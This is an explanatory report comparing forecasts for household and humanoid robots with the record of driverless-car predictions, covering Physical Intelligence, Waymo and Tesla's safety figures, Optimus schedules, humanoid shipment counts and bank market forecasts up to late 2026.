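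He thinks this can work now because vision-language models give robots some common sense. A model can infer from a slippery-floor sign that someone might fall, without having experienced a fall. Many household mistakes are also easy to see and correct. A robot that folds a shirt badly does little harm and can learn from the attempt and try again, whereas a car that makes a mistake in traffic may injure someone.

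Levine also expects robots to combine skills in ways nobody taught them. One of his company's robots picked up two shirts by accident and put the second back in the bin because it was in the way. Another robot stood a shopping bag back up after it tipped over. The engineers had not deliberately collected data for either response, although Levine suspected that someone had picked up a fallen bag during data collection.

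Levine says much is still missing. He has in mind a household robot that would do chores such as shopping, cooking and laundry for six months or a year from one set of instructions. The model that Patel saw in 2025 used about one second of visual memory. π0.7 uses a few seconds, plus a written record of earlier subtasks that helps it choose the next one. Levine thinks short memory matters less for practised movements than for planning, which he connects to Moravec's paradox, but a robot that runs a house would also have to plan.

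In April 2026, according to Exame, he said progress was faster than he had expected. He has a financial interest in that view, but he also works with the robots every day and probably sees more of their failures than outsiders do.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that it will happen soon. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. That scale is plausible, since someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 84,000 years to get through 11 trillion words. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's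 would take 100,000 years to collect.

The ratio is more informative than the waiting time, since companies can collect data faster every year. If the stock of robot data doubled annually from one year's worth in 2025, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. If it grew tenfold annually, it would get there in five, in line with Levine's median. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would produce that much in one year, but someone would first have to find enough useful work for them.

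Levine estimated a much smaller gap. When Patel asked how his company's data compared with internet-scale data, Levine said it was fairer to compare them with the datasets used to train models on several kinds of input, such as text and images. Those datasets were 10 to 100 times larger than his company's. He warned that such counts are difficult because successive moments of a robot's experience are so alike. Nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs, and Levine thinks it is more useful to ask how much a robot needs before it can start doing paid work and collecting data for itself.

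Goldberg's comparison also assumes that robots must learn as much from their own data as language models learned from text. Vision-language-action models start with what their parent models learned from the internet, so the robot data mainly have to teach movement. The π0.7 results suggest two other ways to reduce the amount of robot data needed. Recordings from a light, cheap robot helped a heavy industrial one fold shirts, and the system learned new sequences from spoken-style instructions without any new recordings of movements. Neither method has fully made up for the shortage of robot data, since success rates still fall when the task or the robot is new.

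Goldberg's remedy is close to Levine's flywheel. Ambi's sorting machines had handled over 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years' worth of data, far more than the largest dataset in his comparison. The machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. The two men differ mainly over how to build the first useful robots. Goldberg would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of where an arm should move, because engineers can test each part separately. Levine relies more on one general model.

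The finding about variety is a problem for both of them. Twenty-two years of parcel-sorting data cover many parcels but few tasks. A flywheel that starts with a narrow job may produce a very good parcel sorter but collect little data that would help a robot learn to cook.

### Is touch the missing ingredient?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

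Brooks then argues that skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks notes that Figure and Tesla, which both make humanoid robots, planned to train them largely on videos of people. If videos leave out the touch information that guides the hand, training on more of them will not supply it.

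Brooks also suspects that companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their models map what the sensors detect at each moment to an action, while people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects no company to deploy a profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity before September 2035. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots to match human workers at manual jobs within decades. His own company, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

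The π0.7 results weaken a broad version of Brooks's argument. The model's inputs are images, joint positions and prompts, with no touch sensors, and its robots have simple two-jaw parallel grippers, yet they fold shirts, peel vegetables and make espresso. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson proposed a "robot Olympics" of everyday tasks that current humanoids could not do. Physical Intelligence has tested its models in "Robot Olympics" experiments that include making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out.

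But Holson had also pointed out that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force or precision, and that a camera can check the grip. Robots could therefore succeed at laundry even if Brooks is right. A better test would be a task in which the fingers hide the object or force matters more than position, such as lighting a match or threading a nut.

The match experiment can support either side. The woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. If losing touch made a robot four times slower but no less successful, a robot working 24 hours a day would do as much as a person does in six hours. That could be good enough for some factories, but it would be much less acceptable in a restaurant kitchen, where speed matters, or when a fumble would break something.

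### Reliability over a long chore

A robot that can't recover from errors and completes each step with probability p will finish a chore of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step chore about 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 95% of the time. To finish that chore 99 times out of 100, it could fail only about one step in 5,000.

Error recovery changes the result a great deal. Suppose the robot notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors. The chance that a step fails for good is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the whole chore succeeds with probability

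(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

| Success per step at first attempt | Share of errors repaired | Success on a 50-step chore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 0.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | None | 61% |
| 99% | 50% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 99.9% | None | 95% |

Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making the robot err one-tenth as often. This is why Levine emphasizes correctable mistakes so much, and why recordings of failures can be useful if they show a robot how to recover. Recovery takes time, though, and a robot with 90% success per step would have to repair about five errors in every 50-step chore.

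The formula treats errors as independent, but they often are not. Suppose a robot works perfectly in 99 kitchens and fails at every step in the hundredth because of the lighting. Its average success per step is 99%, and it completes 99% of its chores instead of the 61% the formula gives. But trying again in the hundredth kitchen will not help. Recovery also fails when the robot doesn't notice a mistake or can't undo it, as when it has dropped a glass.

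People can handle some of the remaining errors. If a parcel robot needs help three times an hour and each problem takes a minute to fix, one person can look after at most 20 robots. A warehouse can provide that help more easily than a family can, especially if the family bought the robot so that nobody would have to stay at home.

A household robot must therefore meet a much stricter standard. If it carries out 500 steps a day and its owners will tolerate one mistake a month that it cannot repair, it can make such a mistake only once in 15,000 steps. An 80% or 90% success rate on single tasks gives little idea of whether a robot is close to this. To show with 95% confidence that its robot had met the standard, a company would need about 45,000 steps without such a mistake, which would take one robot three months of daily work in homes.

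## What happened to the predictions of driverless cars?

Driverless cars give the longest record of dated predictions about AI in the physical world. Company leaders began setting dates in 2012, and almost all of those dates passed without the promised result. The cars did arrive, but later, in fewer places and with more human help than promised. By October 2026 Waymo, which began as a Google project, was running driverless taxis in 15 American cities.

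### The promises

| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected families in Phoenix rode from 2017 with safety drivers; a driverless public service opened there in October 2020 |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His team is committed to making sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence at 16 | Missed |
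| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without steering wheels or pedals, in high volume, in a ride service by 2021 | Missed; the Ford-backed developer Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years; private car ownership nearly over in big US cities by 2025 | Missed on both counts |
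| October 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Large fleets of driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed; Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |
| July 2020 | Musk | Basic functions for driving anywhere without a person complete in 2020 | Missed |
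| January 2022 | Musk | Full self-driving safer than a person in 2022 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Musk | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Musk | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |

Brin's promise was the most modest and came closest to being kept. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon have dexterous hands, keeps a longer list of 20 predictions by executives. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, found that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. He applies a strict definition of driverless, but the promises about large fleets would have failed under a looser one too.

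Tesla's predicted date for driverless cars slipped by more than nine years in just under eleven. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy around the end of 2017. In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that customers' cars might drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). This was a more limited promise than Musk's, because the cars would drive alone only inside the zones of Tesla's own taxi service. Tesla had also told some owners who paid for the feature that their cars' computers could not support it.

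### Waymo in late 2026

*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that in October Waymo had 15 more American cities "up next" and planned to open in London and Tokyo. Waymo gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week with about 4,000 vehicles, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In 2025 it had averaged about 290,000 a week.

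Waymo's cars also appear to be safer than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to June 2026. That is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 per million miles for people driving in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent.

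These are Waymo's own figures. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) explains that Waymo bases the human rate partly on police reports and partly on an estimate, a 32% correction for minor crashes that drivers do not report. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Infobae reports a fairer objection, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which new cars driven by people also have.

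The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, according to Clubic.

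Whether the service can make money is less clear. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites data from California's regulator showing that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas.

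### Tesla, China and the end of Cruise

Tesla had driven nearly 2 million miles with no supervisor in the car, according to its third-quarter report, which is quoted in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is less than 1% of Waymo's distance, but the total had grown quickly from 380,000 miles in late July. On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving.

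Tesla's driverless service covers parts of Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. According to UA.News, it runs mostly on low-speed routes that avoid highways and the more complex parts of each city. In the San Francisco area, California's rules still require a safety driver in every Tesla taxi.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla reports no injuries in its first 3.1 million driverless miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If the reports are complete and the comparison is fair, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The distance is still too short to compare Tesla with Waymo. At Waymo's rate, 3.1 million miles would produce about two injury crashes, and the chance of none would be roughly one in eight, or higher on easy routes.

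Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also operate driverless taxis in China. Baidu reported a peak of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, so large services do not depend on one company or one country's rules.

Cruise, General Motors's driverless-car company, was by Brooks's account the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not entirely open about what had happened. The accident and Cruise's poor handling of it led General Motors to suspend the service late that year and close it in December 2024.

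### Brooks's forecasts of January 2018

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018, in response to what he later called "an immense amount of hype" (Brooks 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he gave a "no earlier than" year. For a few, he also gave a year by which he expected the event. He marked some as "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

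| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and other restrictions | No earlier than 2021 | Held by his definition; arguable by a looser one |
| Such services in ten major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Held; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Likely to hold |
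| Driverless taxis with any pick-up and drop-off point in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Too pessimistic, unless remote help disqualifies Waymo |
| A city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 to 2031 | Probably too optimistic |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Held, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5% |

Brooks grades his own predictions, and the grades depend on what he counts as driverless. He originally meant a car that needs no human help, even remotely. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because people assist the cars remotely and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. He labels such cases "hemming and hawing". His definition is consistent with what companies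 promised in 2018, but for a passenger who only wanted a ride without a driver, the service arrived about eight years before Brooks's date.

The form of his predictions also makes them hard to prove wrong. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would have a perfect record for decades. Only one of the 18 predictions in his list on cars also has a latest date, and he now thinks that one may fail. His dates were still informative in 2018, because executives were promising the same things for 2019 to 2021 and he turned out to be a much better guide than they were.

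In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) declared his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 cities before 2028 correct, 18 months early. Brooks relaxed the definition to allow remote operators, but not safety drivers in the front seats. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold to 50 in 2027. Waymo had reached 15 by October. It would have 30 if it opened every city it lists as next, or 45 if it tripled from 15, so Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

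He may also have dismissed Tesla too soon. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, which has small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco, mattered in the United States. He also wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By September Tesla had removed the safety monitors from most of its cars outside the San Francisco area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

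### Why the dates slipped

A car can handle almost everything on the road and still be far from ready, because the remaining problems are rare and therefore slow to find and fix. Suppose 100 test cars each drive 100 miles a day. If the software fails once every 1,000 miles, engineers see ten failures a day. If it fails once every million miles, they wait 100 days for a single failure, and the cars must then drive several million more miles to show whether the repair worked. Each tenfold improvement therefore takes about ten times as much driving as the one before. A company that extrapolates from its rapid early progress will set its dates too early.

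Proving that the cars are safe takes even longer. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and passed 250 million only in the spring of 2026. Clubic reports that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

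Remote assistance let companies start service before the software could handle every case. According to Brooks, Waymo has customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers paid about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Brooks thought cars needed remote advice every few miles. In the California data, the need appears much less frequent. Cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles, though that count may not include help given to moving cars.

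At that rate, routine help is cheap. The stops average about 73 an hour across California, so if each took three minutes, fewer than four people would be busy at a typical moment. But many cars can need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. A company has to plan its staffing for days like that, which reduces the saving from doing without drivers.

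Preparing each city also slows expansion. Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to map a city, then tests there with specialists on board before opening to the public. Tesla rejects detailed maps, so Musk promised "a general solution that works anywhere". In Teslarati's *Tesla flexes incredible Robotaxi metric that skeptics will hate* (2026), Elluswamy argues that Tesla's record shows cameras alone are enough.

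Tesla has nevertheless expanded city by city. In January 2026 it planned to enter seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June, but it entered only three by then and two more in July, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Its executives blamed local regulations and operational problems that they wanted to solve with a small fleet first. Maps were therefore only part of the reason for slow expansion. Permission to operate can also shrink after a service opens, as can the service itself. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and did not return to them until the end of July.

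### Do household and factory robots face the same delay?

Robots that do low-risk work can skip much of the safety testing that driverless cars need. One robot could demonstrate the household standard discussed earlier, one unrepaired mistake a month, in about three months of daily work. A car that drove 50,000 miles a year would need 5,000 years to cover 250 million miles. Robots lose this advantage in jobs where they could seriously hurt someone, such as lifting an elderly person out of bed. Brooks predicted in 2018 that no robot would help elderly people with several such tasks before 2028, and he knows of no reliable demonstration of even one.

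Robot makers also need fewer permits. A company can sell a machine to factories in 50 cities without negotiating with 50 city governments, so regulation should slow robots less than it slowed driverless taxis.

Household robots are at a disadvantage to driverless cars because their tasks vary more. Driving is one job with three main controls, for steering, power and brakes, on roads built to common standards. A household robot has to control arms and hands and handle objects that differ from one home to the next. Waymo can also spread the cost of preparing a city over thousands of rides a day, while preparing a home has to pay for itself in that home. Brooks, whose former company has sold 55 million cleaning robots, wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. Physical Intelligence's tests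 in unfamiliar kitchens do not contradict him, because they tested how well robots handled objects, not whether they could find their way through the whole house.

Factories and warehouses are closer to the conditions in which driverless cars have worked. A customer can keep the robot to one area and a few tasks, much as Waymo keeps its cars to mapped zones. Staff are also nearby when something goes wrong, which is not the case for a stranded taxi. Brooks says his current company's warehouse robots need no remote operators, partly because any worker can take hold of one and redirect it.

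The history of driverless cars is a rough standard for judging Sergey Levine's forecast. Google's project began in 2009, took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, and took six more to reach 15 cities. Levine's median forecast for a robot that runs a household was five years from September 2025. That is less than half the time Google took to open its service, and running a household is a more varied job than driving. He can reply that robots now start with far more capable AI than cars did in 2009. Tesla's driverless distance grew about eightfold between late July and mid-October 2026, which shows how quickly a service can expand once its software is good enough. But Tesla had years of recordings from customers who drove its cars and corrected the cars' mistakes, and no maker of household robots has anything comparable.

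## How have the schedules for humanoid robots held up?

Elon Musk's dates for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, have slipped much as his dates for driverless cars did. Tesla now builds Optimus on a production line, but outside customers cannot buy one and the company has not disclosed how many it has made. Chinese companies have shipped thousands of humanoids, but few of these robots do work that an employer would otherwise pay a person for. Robots have clearly beaten at least one old forecast, by outrunning the best human runners about two years earlier than predicted.

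### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Musk announced Optimus on 19 August 2021 as a general-purpose robot for dangerous, repetitive and unwanted work, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is sending its humanoid Optimus robot to the Boston Marathon* (2026). The table lists the main dates and quantities he has given since.

| Date of statement | Promise or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Kept |
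| April 2022 | Production of a first version, hopefully in 2023 | Missed |
| September 2022 | Tesla takes orders in three to five years | Open until September 2027 |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Outside sales, perhaps by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots built in 2025, doing useful work by the end of the year | Missed |
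| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Missed |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Far behind in both years |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | Household chores within 12 to 18 months | Due between November 2027 and May 2028 |

By July 2025 Tesla had built only hundreds of the 5,000 robots it planned for that year, according to a report by The Information cited in BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed*. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus "in a material way" and that the robots there were mainly learning.

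In the 21 months between April 2024 and January 2026, Tesla pushed back its date for selling humanoid robots to outside customers by two years, to the end of 2027. The date hasn't changed since, which is an improvement, but it is still a year away, and Tesla has usually announced delays closer to the deadline. Musk's most cautious forecast, from September 2022, could still come true if Tesla opens orders by September 2027.

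### Production without a unit count

On 21 October 2026 Tesla reported that it had begun to build Optimus on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) quotes the company as claiming to have proved that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. But the start of production is loosely defined. Three months earlier, *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (PYMNTS, 2026) had already described the robot as in production at the same factory.

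Tesla's report listed the Fremont line as in "early ramp" but gave no unit count or price (Infobae, 2026). The company also did not disclose orders or revenue from the robot (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Tesla plans for the line to make a million robots a year and wants a second line in Texas to reach ten million. Musk said Fremont would need at least a year to reach its full rate of about 20,000 a week.

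*Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put Tesla's third-quarter output at hundreds of robots a week, about ten times the second-quarter rate. Tesla has not confirmed this. Even at 900 robots a week for the whole second half of the year, Tesla would make about 23,000, less than half the 50,000 Musk had forecast for 2026.

Many of these robots will not do productive work at first. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", because Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). At 500 robots a week, Tesla would need 20 to 40 weeks to build that many. It could therefore increase output for most of a year without showing that the robots are useful to anyone else.

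Musk expects to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, once Tesla has solved problems with the AI, the hands and durability. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that a Tesla engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts and said its custom gears were not yet reliable enough. The fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant wear, and they cannot heal as skin does.

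Durability matters as much as skill for the cost of the work. Musk is quoted in La Opinión's *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?* (2026) as saying that the robot must not wear out after a month. A robot that costs $20,000, roughly the price Tesla was aiming for in 2025, and works 20 hours a day would cost about $33 per hour of work if it lasted one month. If it lasted three years, it would cost less than $1 per hour. Both figures cover only the machine itself. Until Tesla makes the robot durable enough, it might cost more than a person even if it could do the job perfectly.

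At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk again gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for a very useful robot made at scale. He said demonstrations were relatively easy and the hard part was working reliably for long periods without engineers nearby, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). He also said customers could probably get the robot "in about a year", according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*. Tesla is not taking reservations yet. When an event organiser suggested that they might open in December, Musk replied "No", according to *Tesla Aktie*.

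### The promised video and other demonstrations

In October Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Four weeks later he again said the video might take one or two months, according to IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来 12-18 个月 Optimus 人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). It had apparently not appeared by the annual meeting. Tesla could still meet the first deadline, 21 December, but the second estimate extends to the middle of January.

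Tesla exhibited its newest Optimus at the Humanoids Summit in California on 1 and 2 December, where staff said the company was testing it intensively, according to 聯合新聞網's *矽谷人形機器人峰會 美國製造崛起、中企受衝擊浮現*. In the same week, Tesla and SpaceX presented "Groktimus", an AI that operates a computer in real time. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it played a computer game. Playing a game does not test a robot's hands, balance or durability, though such software might eventually help to control one.

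Viewers of humanoid robot demonstrations have reason to ask whether a person is controlling the robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while remote operators controlled some of what they did. Tesla did not explain this during the show. In Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles knocked some over, raised its hands towards its face and fell backwards. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator removing a virtual-reality headset, but that is only a guess, and BGR found no comment from Tesla.

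Musk has made the same criticism of his competitors. In November he argued that many humanoid demonstrations were scripted, and that a robot told to pick up an apple would fail if someone moved the table. Figure, an American company and one of his targets, responded on 23 November with a 41-second clip in which its robot picks up an apple, puts it back and finds it again after a person moves the table. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, called the demonstration fully autonomous. The clip addresses Musk's example, but Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* (2026) points out that a single company video is not independent verification.

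Figure's tests in homes are more informative because the company also counted failures. Its robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, in 30 homes they had not visited before, according to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* (2026). The tasks included making beds, folding towels and putting away toys. If each of these had a 56% chance of success and failures were independent, a robot would finish all three about 18% of the time. Figure did the counting itself, but a company that wanted only to impress people would probably not have published a 56% success rate.

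### Robots shipped and work done

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, while IDC, another research firm, estimated about 18,000. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped the most. Omdia estimated roughly 5,200 for AgiBot and 4,200 for Unitree, although Unitree claimed more than 5,500. Omdia's estimate for the American companies Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics was only about 150 each. There is no full-year count for 2026 yet, but Unitree's founder said early in the year that he expected the company to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids by the end of it.

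Many of Unitree's customers are universities and developers, who want a robot to study or program. Its G1 costs about $16,000, which a laboratory can afford. 聯合新聞網 found that Chinese exhibitors at the Humanoids Summit were mainly presenting their robots for academic research. Other customers buy humanoids to entertain visitors or rent them out for events. These sales confirm forecasts that companies could make and sell thousands of humanoids, but not forecasts that humanoids would take over manual work.

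Some American companies have shipped far fewer robots but published more about the work those robots do. Agility's robot Digit has carried plastic storage boxes in a warehouse in Georgia since 2024, and the company reported in November 2025 that Digit had moved 100,000 of them. That is roughly 190 a day, or a little over three hours' work for a person moving one box a minute. Figure reported that its earlier model loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours of operation during an 11-month trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina. A full-time employee would have worked more hours in those 11 months. Both robots did paid or commercially relevant work, but on a very small scale.

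The companies' own schedules have had mixed results:

| Company | Schedule | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | A factory designed to make up to 10,000 robots a year, announced in 2023 | About 150 shipped in 2025, by Omdia's estimate |
| 1X | Robots in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of 2025 | Opened orders for its home robot in October 2025, with deliveries from 2026 |
| Boston Dynamics | Atlas sorts parts in Hyundai's Georgia car factory from 2028 and does assembly work from 2030 | Not yet due |
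| Unitree | 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 | Year not over |

1X was unusually open about teleoperation. Buyers of its $20,000 robot, NEO, could book a session in which an employee remotely steers it through a chore it can't do alone. Customers who do this are partly paying for human labour. Boston Dynamics, which has built walking robots for decades and belongs to Hyundai, gave later dates than Tesla for a narrower set of jobs. Lambert considers Boston Dynamics at least as far along as Tesla.

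Governments may delay some schedules even if the technology works. In July 2026 American regulators put advanced foreign-made robots on a restricted list, citing national security, and China announced export controls on some legged robots the day before the summit. Lightberry, an American startup that builds on Unitree hardware, needed a conditional exemption before it could apply for the equipment certification required for import and sale. A year of low shipments could therefore reflect trade policy more than the robots' limits.

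### Forecasts by investment banks

In November 2022 Goldman Sachs forecast a humanoid market of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years. About 14 months later it raised its forecast for 2035 to $38 billion. Morgan Stanley forecast $5 trillion by 2050, including related services such as repair. A $38 billion market in 2035 would have to grow by about 38% a year to reach that size by 2050. These forecasts don't include probabilities and can't be checked for years, so the main evidence about them so far is how much they change. Goldman's sixfold increase in little more than a year suggests that its first figure, its second or both were very uncertain.

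Forecasts of shipments are easier to check. In 2025 Bank of America expected 18,000 humanoids to ship that year and one million in 2030. IDC's count matches the 2025 forecast, but by Omdia's count it was almost 40% too high. From either count, shipments would have to more than double every year to reach a million in 2030. In January Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for Chinese sales in 2026 to 28,000, so at least one bank's near-term forecast had been too low.

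Banks have a commercial interest in humanoid robots because they earn fees when robot companies sell shares and when clients trade them. Unitree's shares, for example, began trading in Shanghai in August 2026. Expectations alone can move prices a lot. *Tesla Aktie* reports that 46 Chinese shares linked to humanoids rose by the daily limit in the week of Tesla's annual meeting, and that media reports attributed this to Tesla's events. The banks' interest does not make their forecasts wrong, but it does give them a reason to predict a large market.

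Musk has an even stronger interest, and his forecasts are larger. At the annual meeting, he guessed that Optimus would eventually bring in 80% of Tesla's revenue, according to ПРАЙМ's *Маск предположил, что Tesla будет получать 80% выручки за счет продаж Optimus* (2026). If revenue from Tesla's other businesses stayed at its present level of about $112 billion a year, Optimus would have to bring in about $450 billion a year to reach that share. At $20,000 each, Tesla would have to sell about 22 million robots a year, twice the planned capacity of the Fremont and Texas lines together. Musk called the figure a rough guess, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026), and he gave no date for it.

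### Running early, folding late

AI researchers have no product to sell in most of these cases, but their forecasts for robots were not reliably better. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents estimated when AI would reach three physical milestones:

| Milestone | Median forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 | Apparently not reached |
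| Assemble any Lego set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | Apparently not reached |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | Spring 2028 | Speed reached in April 2026 |

Laundry is the closer of the two late milestones to being met. It requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop employee, who folds a shirt in seconds. Physical Intelligence's robots already fold shirts, but less reliably than an employee, so the median forecast for laundry is already more than four years too early.

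Running improved much faster. At the first half-marathon for humanoids, in Beijing in April 2025, the winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. It fell once and needed several battery changes, and only six of the 21 starters finished. A year later, a robot made by Honor, a Chinese phone company, won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, also faster than any person has run that distance.

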